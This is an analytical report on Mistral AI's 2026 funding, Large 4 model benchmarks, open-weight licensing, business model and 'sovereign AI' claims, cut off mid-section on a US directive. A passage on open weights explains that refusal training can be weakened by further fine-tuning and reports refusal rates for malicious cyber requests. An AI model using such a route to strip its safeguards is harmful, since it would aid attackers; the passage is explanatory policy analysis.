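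Large 4 is some evidence that a lab can manage with little computing power. Stock told Nolan that its 10-megawatt cluster was "a fraction of what all the competitors use", though he gave no figures for them. The model came close to the best Chinese open models on some tests.

### Research lab or landlord?

Some people concluded from all this building that Mistral was turning from a research lab into a seller of data-centre capacity. The argument began in August, when Mistral announced the compute units and said in the same post that it would also run other developers' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Olivier Sichel, the head of Caisse des Dépôts, meant it as praise when he called Mistral a "European neocloud", a term for companies such as Nebius and Nscale that rent out AI chips. The French Tech Journal, however, described a "general freakout" over the news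 that Mistral would build compute mainly for inference.

The September round revived the argument. Mealha wrote that much of the money was going "into concrete rather than code", pointing to Mensch's plans for data centres. The blog post *Mistral raises three billion and Anthropic raises 65* made the fullest case, noting that Mistral had committed €4 billion to data centres, that its largest model dated from December 2025 with no successor in sight, and that the most interesting model on its platform was now Chinese. The author had given up on Mistral's assistant because the models "stopped keeping up", but thought that hosting the Chinese model, GLM, in France was a good move.

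Mistral denied that it was changing course. "We are not giving up on having frontier AI models," its head of communications, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, said on the day of the announcement. Mensch told the Financial Times that training and scaling models was "really the purpose of this fundraising". Bergqvist, the finance chief, told Landauro and Howcroft that the money would go into Mistral's models and frontier research.

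Mistral AI's announcement lists "frontier research" as the first use of the money, ahead of compute for training, infrastructure and sales, so the blog post is wrong to argue that the announcement gives research a minor place. But the order of the list doesn't show how much Mistral will spend on each item, and the company has not published a budget.

By Foxconn's figures, racks of computers make up about 70% of the cost of a data centre, so "concrete" is also a misleading word for what Mistral is buying. Mistral can use the same processors to train a model one month and serve customers the next, and Linklaters describes Bruyères-le-Châtel as a site for both. Spending on data centres would be evidence against Mistral only if the company rented out most of the chips.

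The critics lost their best evidence in October with Large 4, a much bigger model that Mistral had been training on its own chips while they were writing. Their worry about the future is harder to dismiss, because Microsoft and the five anchor customers have already reserved an undisclosed part of the capacity that Mistral is about to build. But if Mistral reached 200 megawatts and its customers took half, the half left for its own work would still be ten times the power of the cluster that trained Large 4.

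## How close are Mistral's models to the best ones?

When Mistral announced its record round in September 2026, its best model was far behind the American labs' models and the best Chinese open ones. Mistral Large 4, released in October, closed most of the gap with the Chinese models. By early December it was still roughly four to five months behind the best open model and seven to eight months behind the best closed one.

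### At the time of the round

Most of the independent evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on models from many developers. It combines the results into one score from 0 to 100, the Intelligence Index, using the method described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Six days after the round, Wise Desk's *Mistral IA : doutes malgré la hausse de valorisation* (2026) reported that Mistral's best model scored 15, putting Mistral second from last in the ranking, while Anthropic's Claude Fable came top with 53.

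The model that scored 15 was probably Medium 3.5, since Wise Desk writes that Mistral had not updated its best model since April and Artificial Analysis dates Medium 3.5 to that month. Mistral's largest model, Large 3, was older and weaker. It had 675 billion parameters and came out on 2 December 2025, according to Liesenfeld (2025). It scored only 9 on an earlier version of the index, where Artificial Analysis grouped it with models that answer without reasoning through the problem first.

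Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that on 1 September the best open model was only three points behind the best closed model on the same index, so being open did not explain Mistral's low score.

Mistral's share of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to hundreds of models, had fallen from 6% to 2% in a year, according to the blog Café Tech, which Wise Desk quotes. The amount of text Mistral's models processed there had stayed level while other model developers' volumes grew strongly.

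### A trillion parameters, 49 billion at a time

Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October, two days later than it had told Franzen (2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'*). Between those dates, security companies and government authorities tested the model while Mistral kept training it.

Large 4 has about 1 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, a design called a mixture of experts. An ordinary model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture of experts, large parts of the network are divided into separate blocks, the "experts", and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Large 4's router picks four of 128 experts, and one more is always on (Maier, 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*). The router and the experts develop together in training. Nobody assigns an expert to a subject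 such as law or chemistry, and the resulting division of labour is often hard to describe in words.

If the 128 experts are the same size and the total is 1.05 trillion parameters, each expert has about 8 billion. The four chosen experts then supply about 32 billion of the 49 billion active parameters, and the other 17 billion are used for every token. Some reports give 52 billion active parameters, which includes the layers that turn text into numbers at the start and back into text at the end.

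The design saves calculation but not memory. Each token takes about as much calculation as it would in an ordinary model of 49 billion parameters, but all trillion parameters must stay in memory because the next token may need different experts. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 2,100 gigabytes. Mistral therefore also released a quantised version, which stores each parameter less precisely. It runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), which a company such as Samsung could fit in a single server.

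Mistral trained the model from scratch in roughly two months on its own chips and then improved it with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a task, such as fixing a program, software checks the result, and training makes the approaches that worked more likely. *Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Mistral ran tens of thousands of attempts in parallel. These produced 33 billion tokens a day, and Mistral used just under half of them to refine the model.

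### Coding

Three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the final release raised Large 4's score on one test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, from 28% to 41%. The test measures how well a model completes programming tasks by typing commands into a computer's terminal. Large 4 scored one point above GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, but that lead is too small to mean much, and Nolan calls it a tie. Anthropic's closed model Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%.

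Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index combines several tests in which a model completes whole software engineering tasks. Large 4 scored 48%, which Mistral calls "effectively tied" with GLM-5.3, and used 47% fewer tokens per task. Fewer tokens mean less chip time, which is an advantage for anyone who runs the model on their own machines.

The preview had scored higher on this index. In early October, Mistral reported 49.8%, the average of the preview's scores on three tests (61.7%, 59.4%, and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench). With the later Terminal-Bench score of 41%, the average would have been 54%. Either the model got worse at the other two tests or, more likely, Artificial Analysis changed the index. The October figures came from private runs, before Artificial Analysis had released the software for the tests. The two index scores are therefore not enough to conclude that Large 4 got worse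 at coding.

FrontierCode 2.0, a private test by the software company Cognition, measures whether the person in charge of a project would accept a model's code changes. Large 4 came first among the open models that Mistral listed, with 19.7%, just ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 19.3%. That lead is too small to mean much, but the low scores suggest that even the best open models usually produce code that a careful maintainer would reject.

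Mistral also reported comparisons by Surge, a company that supplies human graders. The graders saw two answers to the same programming prompt without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Large 4's answer on 64% of prompts against GLM-5.3, 64% against Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 56% against DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and 22% against Claude Opus 5.5. Of the coding results, this is the clearest sign that Large 4 has caught up with the summer's Chinese open models but not with Anthropic.

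| Test | Who ran it | Large 4 | Best other open model listed | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Artificial Analysis | 41% | GLM-5.3, 40% | Mythos 5.1, 60.9% |
| Coding Agent Index | Artificial Analysis | 48% | GLM-5.3, about the same | – |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition | 19.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 19.3% | – |
| Blind comparison of code | Surge | – | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, preferred on 44% of prompts | Opus 5.5, preferred on 78% |
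| Cyber Index | Artificial Analysis | 51% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 57% | – |
| CyberGym-E2E | Artificial Analysis | 79% | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 79% | – |

### Cybersecurity

Mistral's Pierre Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". His claim about cybersecurity conflicts with Mistral's own chart. On the Cyber Index, which measures how well a model finds, reproduces and repairs security flaws, Large 4 scored 51%, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57% and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, at 56%.

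The claim has more support on one of the index's tests, CyberGym-E2E, in which the model has to reproduce and patch real flaws in open-source software. The preview scored 82%, which Mistral called the highest of any model. The final version scored 79%, level with Xiaomi's model. But Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero because they refuse to do the test, so the result partly measures refusals rather than skill, as Maier points out. The reason for a low score makes no difference to a security team that needs the work done, but the scores don't show which model is more capable.

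### Overall scores

Mistral chose which of these results to publicise. Large 4 does less well on the Intelligence Index, which covers a wider range of work. The preview scored 38 in October, one point below DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and ranked 64th of 225 models, according to 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, places Large 4 behind open models from the Chinese companies Xiaomi, Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek.

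The preview was also expensive to run. Nolan reports that Artificial Analysis put its cost per task at over four times that of comparable open models. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called this its biggest flaw. Mistral has since cut the average cost per task from $4.21 to $2.06 and the average time from 25 minutes to 15, according to Artificial Analysis. If the cost of the comparable models hasn't changed, Large 4 is still about twice as expensive.

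On 27 October Artificial Analysis replaced its index with a harder version, in which 60% of the tests are private or have secret answers, so developers can't train their models on them, deliberately or by accident. The preview of Mistral Large 4 fell from 38 to 25, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in ActuIA. A dozen open models, those with published or promised weights, lost between 12 and 16 points. Familiarity with the old tests may have raised the open models' earlier scores, or the new tests may contain more of the difficult work that closed models do better. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right.

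The final weights score 26 on the new index, only one point more than the preview. Medium 3.5, probably the model that scored 15 in September, scores 5 on the new index. Large 4 is therefore a big improvement on what Mistral had when it raised the money, but the three weeks of extra training mainly made it cheaper and better at particular coding tasks.

Raschka (2026), an AI researcher who catalogues open models, breaks the 26 points down into four equally weighted categories. Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, such as preparing business documents, and 31.7 for general knowledge and reasoning. It scores 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

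The coding figure is surprisingly low for a model that Mistral markets for coding. Raschka calculates it as 60% FrontierCode and 40% Terminal-Bench. With the scores in Mistral's announcement, 19.7% and 41%, it would be 28.2, so Artificial Analysis must have measured a lower score on at least one of the two. Artificial Analysis uses its own version of FrontierCode, and the software that connects a model to a test can also change the result. Buyers will probably get results closer to the lower figure unless their set-up resembles the one Mistral used.

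### How many months behind?

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a gap in points. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score, finds the first publicly available closed model that reached it and counts the days since. He uses the Progress Index, a second scale from Artificial Analysis, which the company builds with item response theory, a statistical method from school examinations. The method estimates question difficulty and candidate ability together, so that candidates who took different exams can be placed on one scale.

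On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368 points. The best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out six days after Large 4's, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

Raschka's comparison leaves out Large 4, but Large 4's lag can be estimated from that of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Large 4 preview scored somewhat lower than Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index, while the final version beats Kimi K3 on the coding and cybersecurity tests above. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, dates Kimi K3 to July 2026, and Raschka puts it 95 days behind the closed models at launch. If Large 4 is about as capable as Kimi K3, a closed model had reached that level between late March and late April, six to seven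 months before Mistral published Large 4's weights on 29 October. By 3 December, the lag was seven to eight months.

Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind the closed models on that date, and Large 4 was four to five months further behind. Mistral was much closer on coding, where it matched GLM-5.3 two to three months after that model came out in August.

The estimate could easily be off by a month or two, because it treats Large 4 and Kimi K3 as equals. It also counts only publicly available models, and labs may have reached the same level privately earlier. But a lag of this size fits the other evidence. Mozilla estimates that open models generally trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete, and Large 4 is behind the best open models.

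Mistral describes Large 4 as far better than any other open model from Europe or the United States. That was probably true for about a month, until Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December. Ergo performs at a level that no public closed model had reached before June. Large 4 would have to be a good deal better than Kimi K3 to match Ergo.

An earlier Mistral model ranked closer to the top when it was released. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)* gives that model 129 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and ranks it 11th of 93 models at its release, in the top 12%. Large 4's preview was in the top 28% on the Intelligence Index, though the two lists count models differently. Epoch does not appear to have scored Large 4.

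### Is the gap in ability as wide as the gap in value?

In September, Claude Fable scored 3.5 times as high as Mistral's best model, and Anthropic's valuation was 40 times Mistral's. The two ratios are unrelated, so they can't be used to compare the gap in value with the gap in ability.

The ratio between two models' scores depends on which questions the testers choose. Opus 5.5 scored 1.5 times as much as the Large 4 preview under the old index and 2.3 times as much under the new one, although neither model had changed. The ratio would be close to one if the questions were easy enough, and infinite if they were so hard that only Opus 5.5 got any right. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using a single set of tests to compare models over time for a similar reason, which is that every test is a product of its era.

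Test scores also often lack a meaningful zero. One part of the Intelligence Index starts from an Elo rating, a measure used to rank chess players by who beats whom. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000. Models rated 1,000 and 1,500 score 25% and 50%, so one appears twice as good as the other. Without the subtraction, they would score 50% and 75%, a ratio of 1.5. Money has a real zero, so a company valued at $20 billion is worth twice as much as one valued at $10 billion in any currency.

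Even if we could measure a model's ability perfectly, we would have no reason to expect prices to rise in proportion to it. On a job with 50 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes in 61% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes in only 8%. A customer might therefore pay a great deal for the first model and nothing for the second.

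Measuring both gaps in months gives a fairer comparison, and by that measure Mistral is further behind in valuation than in model quality. Large 4 was six to seven months behind the best closed models when it came out. In valuation, Mistral was more than a year behind Anthropic, which was valued at $183 billion in September 2025, 7.5 times Mistral's valuation a year later. Mistral was also more than a year behind in revenue. Anthropic's sales were running at $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, while Mistral's target for the end of 2026 was $1 billion according to its finance chief and €1 billion according to Café Tech.

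Moonshot's growth suggests that a better model can still increase a company's sales quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, and Café Tech reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $300 million in June to $1 billion in August. Mistral is aiming for roughly the same annualised revenue by December, but it released Large 4 only two months before that deadline, when Moonshot already had a better model.

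## Why does Mistral rely on open models, and how does it earn money from them?

Open models give large organisations a reason to choose Mistral over a developer with better closed ones. Mistral earns money by running the models, adapting them and connecting them to customers' systems, which most organisations find hard to do alone. The risk is that other companies can sell the same services using Mistral's models or better Chinese ones.

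### Why publish the weights?

Mensch argues on political grounds that open source is essential to ensuring that the best AI "does not end up concentrated in the hands of a few actors" (Dotson, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for Mistral Large 4*). *Mistral CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports his commercial argument, that closed providers keep their customers' data and then compete with them, and notes that this pitch leads customers to Mistral. Lample told Ortiz (2026), in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*, that a company can build its cyber defences on an open model without fearing that the developer will suddenly retire it.

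Mistral could offer much of this without publishing model weights. In May 2025 it released Medium 3 without open weights, and Willison (2025) noted that the company was also selling an enterprise product that customers could host themselves.

Because Mistral publishes its models, customers can try them for free and keep a working copy if the company raises its prices, changes hands or fails. That protection matters more with a three-year-old company than it would with Microsoft.

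### From download to contract

Suppose a bank has 5,000 employees who want help searching documents and writing code. Its engineers download Large 4 from Hugging Face, a public library of AI models, and run it on the bank's own computers. The licence lets the bank do this for free (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*), so Mistral earns nothing from it.

The bank still has to buy hardware. The full version of the model needs eight of Nvidia's B300 processors. They cost about $480,000 in total, based on the price of about $60,000 each implied by Mistral's bank loan in March. If they last four years, that is about $120,000 a year before electricity and staff.

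The bank could send its requests to Mistral's servers instead. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens the model reads and $2.10 per million it writes. If the model reads 2 million tokens a month for each employee and writes 200,000, the bank's monthly bill is:

10,000 × $0.70 + 1,000 × $2.10 = $9,100

That is about $109,000 a year, so the bank saves nothing by running the model itself at this volume and would do so for control instead.

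Mistral can charge more for guarantees. Its August price list adds 75% for "Enterprise APIs", which include control over where data is processed, promised service levels and better support. If the surcharge applied to Large 4, the bank would pay $191,000 a year.

Next, the bank may want a model trained on its own products and rules. Mistral sells a service called Forge for training and testing custom models, and trained Large 4 in the same software environment. For finished tools, the bank could buy Vibe, an AI agent for long tasks, or Studio, which companies use to build, test and run their own agents. Studio also keeps a register of a company's agents, data sets and workflows. After years of building on Studio, a bank will find it harder to leave than to swap one model for another. Mistral promises that customers are "never locked into a single vendor's roadmap", but open weights prevent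 lock-in only for the model itself.

Finally, the bank may pay Mistral to send engineers to make everything work. The French state, for example, has a €6 million contract that, according to *Mistral raises three billion and Anthropic raises 65*, covers licences and engineers seconded to ministries for three projects, on cybersecurity, fraud detection and high-volume litigation. At €3 million a year, the contract is worth about 18 times what the imaginary bank would pay for its hosted service, including the surcharge.

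| What the bank needs | What it can buy from Mistral | How it can avoid paying Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Nothing, if the licence covers its use | Download the weights |
| Somewhere to run it | Hosted access, or rented processors | Use its own servers or another cloud |
| A model trained on its own data | Forge | Train the model itself, or hire a consultancy |
| Agents and applications | Studio and Vibe | Use other software, or write its own |
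| Help with installation | Engineers on site | Use its own staff, or hire a consultancy |

Mistral does not publish its revenue from each of these sources, but hosted access is probably not the largest. Mistral wrote in August that most of its customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. Those customers could often have got the weights for free, so they must be paying mainly for software, support and expertise, or for models that Mistral does not give away.

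### Which models are free, and for whom?

Mistral has changed which uses of its models are free and which are paid several times. It released its first model, Mistral 7B, in 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell a model. Many of its smaller models since then have had the same licence.

In May 2024 Mistral published the weights of Codestral, a programming model, for non-commercial use only. It explained that other companies were building high-margin products with its models, which "sometimes fails to contribute to our success, research, and independence". Mistral's *Model weights* lists Mistral Large and Pixtral Large under a similar research licence. Companies had to buy a licence to use these models in their business.

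| Model | Year | Terms | Who can use it commercially without paying Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | Apache 2.0 | Anyone |
| Codestral | 2024 | Non-production licence | Nobody |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2024 | Research licence | Nobody |
| Medium 3 | 2025 | Weights not published | Nobody |
| Large 3 | 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Anyone |
| Devstral 2 | 2025 | Modified MIT licence | Companies with revenue of up to $20 million a month |
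| Small 4 | 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Anyone |
| Large 4 | 2026 | Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Anyone except companies that sell access to hosted models |

The MIT licence is normally as permissive as Apache 2.0, but Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025) gives no rights to companies above the revenue limit. VentureBeat compares it to a shared office that is free for freelancers but charges bigger firms rent. The limit also covers versions modified by other people, so a large company cannot avoid it by downloading one of those.

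Large 4's licence almost reverses this. A large bank such as HSBC would have had to pay to use Devstral 2, even internally, but can use Large 4 for free. A small start-up that rents out access to models could use Devstral 2 for free but must pay for Large 4. Mistral has not explained the change, but it fits the company's new business. Big companies that run Large 4 themselves may later buy Forge or pay for Mistral's engineers, whereas a company that rents out access to it competes with Mistral's own data centres.

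The restriction on hosts is broad. A company needs Mistral's permission for any commercial use of Large 4 if it or an affiliate sells "Model as a Service", which means giving outsiders hosted access to a model and substantial control over its inputs, settings or training data. A software company can still build Large 4 into a particular feature of its product. It is unclear whether products that let customers type whatever they like need permission, and Cornelißen advises their makers to ask Mistral first.

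Mistral's website can mislead customers about these rules. Its page on subscription plans gives Mistral 7B as an example of a model licensed for "research/individual use" and adds that commercial deployments need a Mistral licence. But Mistral 7B is released under Apache 2.0, which contains no such limit, and Mistral's list of model weights confirms that this licence permits use "without any constraints".

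Mistral withholds or restricts the weights of other products. As of August 2026, it had published no weights for the current Codestral, for its moderation model or for Embed, which turns text into numbers for search, according to rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds*. It published the speech model Voxtral TTS for non-commercial use only. Mistral's June price list also labels OCR 3, which reads scanned documents, as a closed "Premier" model. Businesses can start using these specialised tools quickly, so Mistral can charge for them without providing much extra service.

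### Open weights and open source

Large 4 isn't open source in the strict sense, although Mensch calls it that. Open-source software is free for anyone to use for any purpose, but Large 4's licence excludes hosting companies. Maier considers the exclusion a reasonable business choice but concludes that only "open weights" describes the model accurately.

Liesenfeld accused Mistral of "open-washing" even over Large 3, whose permissive licence lets anyone use it commercially, because Mistral had kept the training data secret. Without documentation of the data, outsiders cannot properly evaluate the model's performance or check whether it complies with the law. The bank can control where Large 4 runs and what it is used for, but it cannot find out exactly what Mistral trained it on.

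### Selling a Chinese model

When Mistral added Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to its platform in August 2026, it ran the model unmodified on its own infrastructure and charged $1.40 per million tokens read and $4.40 per million written.

GLM-5.2 was much better at programming than any model Mistral then had. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 came second to Claude Fable 5 in a ranking based on people's votes on web-development tasks, with 1,593 points to 1,654. That gap means voters would prefer Claude's work to GLM's about 59% of the time. TechCentral.ie's *Mistral to host external models, GLM first* (2026) suggests that customers could use Mistral's models for general tasks and GLM for complex programming, without a second cloud provider.

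The decision surprised people because Mistral had presented itself as Europe's answer to foreign AI. The French Tech Journal reports that Mensch told the Financial Times the decision gave customers a choice while "regional controls" protected their data. He has also argued that control over deployment, infrastructure and data matters more than where a model comes from.

He is right about the data. As noze's *GLM 5.2* points out, customers who use Z.ai's own service send their data to China, where the National Intelligence Law applies. Using GLM on Mistral's servers avoids this. The United States put Z.ai's parent company, Zhipu, on its trade blacklist in January 2025, but this does not prevent anyone from running the published weights. However, hosting the model in France does not show how Z.ai trained it.

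*Mistral raises three billion and Anthropic raises 65* welcomes the move for this reason. Few people can run a model of that size at home, and the blogger would never have sent documents to a service in China, so Mistral offered an alternative to both.

The arrangement also shows how little an open model can earn for its developer. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the ordinary MIT licence, so Mistral could sell access to it without owing Z.ai anything. Mistral's licence for Large 4 forbids other companies from doing the same with that model.

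Mistral therefore depends on Chinese developers releasing models on more generous terms than it offers for its own. Some have already tightened their terms. Moonshot requires companies that host its Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement once their group's revenue passes $20 million, a limit Mistral exceeds. Z.ai cannot take back the weights of GLM-5.2, but it could restrict its next model or keep it closed, and Mistral would then have only an ageing version to sell.

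Mensch hinted that GLM might be a stopgap, telling CNBC that Mistral's next models would be "very competitive". But Mistral seems to have wanted to offer both GLM and its own models. Mistral's *Z.ai GLM 5.2* (2026) marked the model as deprecated on 29 September and directed customers to GLM 5.3, even though the preview of Large 4 was only a week away.

### Can Mistral compete with free Chinese models?

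Paul Murphy, who led Lightspeed's early investment in Mistral and was the first investor on its board, thinks people compare the company with the wrong rivals. In *Mistral's first investor says it is "uniquely positioned"* (Butcher, 2026), he said Mistral could be a "Western counterpart" to China's open models. He argued that many business applications don't need the best model, and that Mistral could have raised another €10 billion to compete at the frontier if that had been its strategy. As an early backer, Murphy has an interest in presenting Mistral's weakness as a choice.

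"Uniquely" is also too strong. Adrien Laurent's *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (2026) counts at least eight major suppliers of commercially relevant open models. Five are Chinese, but Meta and Nvidia are American, and Amazon has since joined them with Ergo, which is probably better than Large 4. Mistral is the only European company of the eight, which matters to buyers who want to avoid both American and Chinese suppliers.

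Another of Murphy's arguments is now less convincing. He said in September that Mistral's models were relatively efficient to deploy, whereas some Chinese models needed huge amounts of memory, but a month later Mistral introduced a model with a trillion parameters.

The main objection to Murphy's view is that Mistral will struggle to charge much for a model when equally good or better ones are free. Between the preview of Large 4 on 6 October and the release of its weights on 29 October, Mistral cut the price from $1.36 to $0.70 per million tokens read and from $4.18 to $2.10 per million written. The imaginary bank's monthly bill would have fallen from $17,780 to $9,100. Mistral may have cut the price because the model had become cheaper to run, but customers could also compare it with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. According to Cornelißen, an average task in Artificial Analysis's tests costs $0.60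 with DeepSeek's model and $2.06 with Large 4, and DeepSeek's model scores higher. The same task costs $5.01 with GLM-5.3, so Mistral undercuts one of its main Chinese rivals.

Mistral also has to compete with other companies that host its open models. When it released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, the model was immediately available from Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, among others, according to TestingCatalog's *Mistral AI released Mistral 3 Large and Ministral 3 under Apache 2.0*. Any of them could in principle charge less for the model than Mistral does, because they don't have to recover the cost of training it. The new licence prevents this for Large 4, but the same companies can still host a Chinese model that is better or cheaper.

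Murphy expects models themselves to become commodities, with more of the value in fine-tuning and applications. Cheap models would then help Mistral, because a bank that spends less on tokens has more to spend on engineers and software. Matt Asay makes a similar case in Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?*. He expects companies to demand the same security, predictability and control from AI as from their other software, and thinks Mistral could sell the layer that provides them. (Asay started thinking about Mistral again only when a man who had once hired him became its marketing chief.)

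But if the value lies in services, it is not obvious why Mistral should train large models. A consultancy could install GLM for the bank without paying for a training run. Mistral's best answer is that engineers who have trained a large model know better how to adapt one, and that some customers will refuse a Chinese model wherever it runs. The second point is plausible for defence ministries and banks, but Murphy gives no figures for how many customers would refuse.

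The evidence on adoption is mixed. Mistral's large customers include BMW, and the head of the shipping group CMA CGM says thousands of its employees already use Mistral's technology. On OpenRouter, where programmers can switch models in seconds, Mistral lost two-thirds of its share in the year before the funding round. Mistral seems to do well with customers who want control and help, and badly with those who care only about a model's quality and price. All of this evidence predates Large 4, which should help most with programmers.

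Some use of Large 4 may bring Mistral no money. Maier reports that Open Math OS, a research platform for mathematicians built entirely on open models, has added it alongside Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Such users spread the model's reputation, and Mistral has to hope that some of them work for companies that will buy its products.

### A model that nobody can recall

One of the main attractions of open models for users is that Mistral cannot withdraw a model's weights once it has published them. Mistral stopped offering Mistral 7B as a hosted service in 2025, but anyone who has the weights can still run it, as systems-analysis.ru notes. Mistral marked GLM-5.2 as deprecated after only 54 days on its platform. Customers who had built a product on the hosted version had to plan a switch, while those with a private copy could keep using it.

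Mistral argues that this matters most in cybersecurity. A team defending a hospital against an attack may need to reproduce the flaw that the attackers used, but a closed model may refuse to help, or its provider may change the rules during the incident. With open weights, the defenders decide what the model may do.

Attackers get the same freedom. After the preview, Mistral reported some cyber misuse of Large 4 in live traffic and promised to tighten the safeguards over the following months. It can do that on its own servers, but people who run the weights themselves get the improved safeguards only if they download a new version, which attackers won't do.

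Mistral did train the model to turn down harmful requests. It reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests on average, using the relevant parts of three public tests. That is the highest figure among the open models it compared:

| Model | Harmful cyber requests refused |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 97% |
| Mistral Large 4 preview | 95% |
| Kimi K3 | 94% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 84% |
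| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51% |

This is a big change for Mistral, whose documentation used to state that its open models were "not tuned for safety" so that users could set their own moderation. About one harmful request in 29 still gets through. Mistral also ran the comparison itself and included no closed models.

The figure also measures only the model as Mistral released it. During training, a model learns to refuse some requests, and this habit is stored in its weights. Anyone who holds the weights can weaken the habit by training the model further. The bank also uses further training to teach the model its own rules, so Mistral can't easily prevent the first use without preventing the second. A closed provider can also watch for suspicious use, filter requests before they reach the model and ban accounts. A private server has these safeguards only if its owner wants them.

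Mistral gives a version with reduced moderation only to vetted partners, but this offers limited protection for the same reason. Outsiders can try to make something similar from the public weights.

Attackers can already use at least two Chinese open models that score higher than Large 4 on cybersecurity, so withholding Large 4 would have denied them little. That argument will no longer hold if Mistral builds the best open model in the world, as it says it wants to. Releasing that model would give attackers new capabilities, and the three weeks of testing before publication would be Mistral's last chance to withhold it.

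## What does Mistral mean by "sovereign AI", and does it deliver it?

Mistral uses "sovereign AI" to mean AI that the customer controls, whatever country its parts come from. Customers get most of that control if they run Mistral's models on their own machines. If they rent its hosted services instead, they replace an American supplier with a French one that depends on American chips.

### Control or nationality?

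In its September announcement, Mistral AI defined sovereignty as control in four areas: an organisation's data stays within its own boundaries, it can control and customise its models, its compute is private and predictable, and it can control and audit the systems it uses. None of these conditions depends on the nationality of the developer, chipmaker or shareholders, so Samsung could meet all four by running a French model on American processors in a South Korean factory.

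Under a stricter definition, the owners, the chips and the applicable law must be domestic too. No European AI company could meet it in full, because Europe has no maker of AI chips to rival Nvidia. Mensch accepts this. On 12 May 2026 he told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath that Europe "obviously" could not compete in AI without depending on companies from elsewhere, according to the transcript, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). He urged deputies to think of sovereignty as bargaining power rather than isolation. A country that imports all its digital services has nothing to withhold in a dispute, whereas one that exports some of them does. (In a white paper on European policy, Mistral AI is less modest and calls for a "self-reliant AI powerhouse".)

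Mistral wants a tougher test for cloud companies. At the same hearing, Audrey Herblin-Stoop, its head of communications, said that having a legal entity in a country was not enough. She said that foreign entities must not control the provider and that the data it stores must never fall under American jurisdiction. She mentioned the Cloud Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction wherever they store it. Mensch added that it also matters where a company reinvests its profits in research.

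The wording matters commercially because the EU is discussing rules that would define a sovereign cloud and could favour European suppliers in public contracts. A test based on ownership and legal jurisdiction would exclude the European subsidiaries of Amazon and Microsoft, but a French company that relies on Nvidia chips could pass.

France already has a similar test, SecNumCloud, which its national cybersecurity agency uses to certify cloud providers. A certified provider must have its headquarters in the EU, and non-EU shareholders may hold no more than 24% each and 39% together. The test does not restrict who makes the chips.

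### Nineteen days in June

Mistral's pitch gained force in June 2026, when the US government cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone but kept its other models running.

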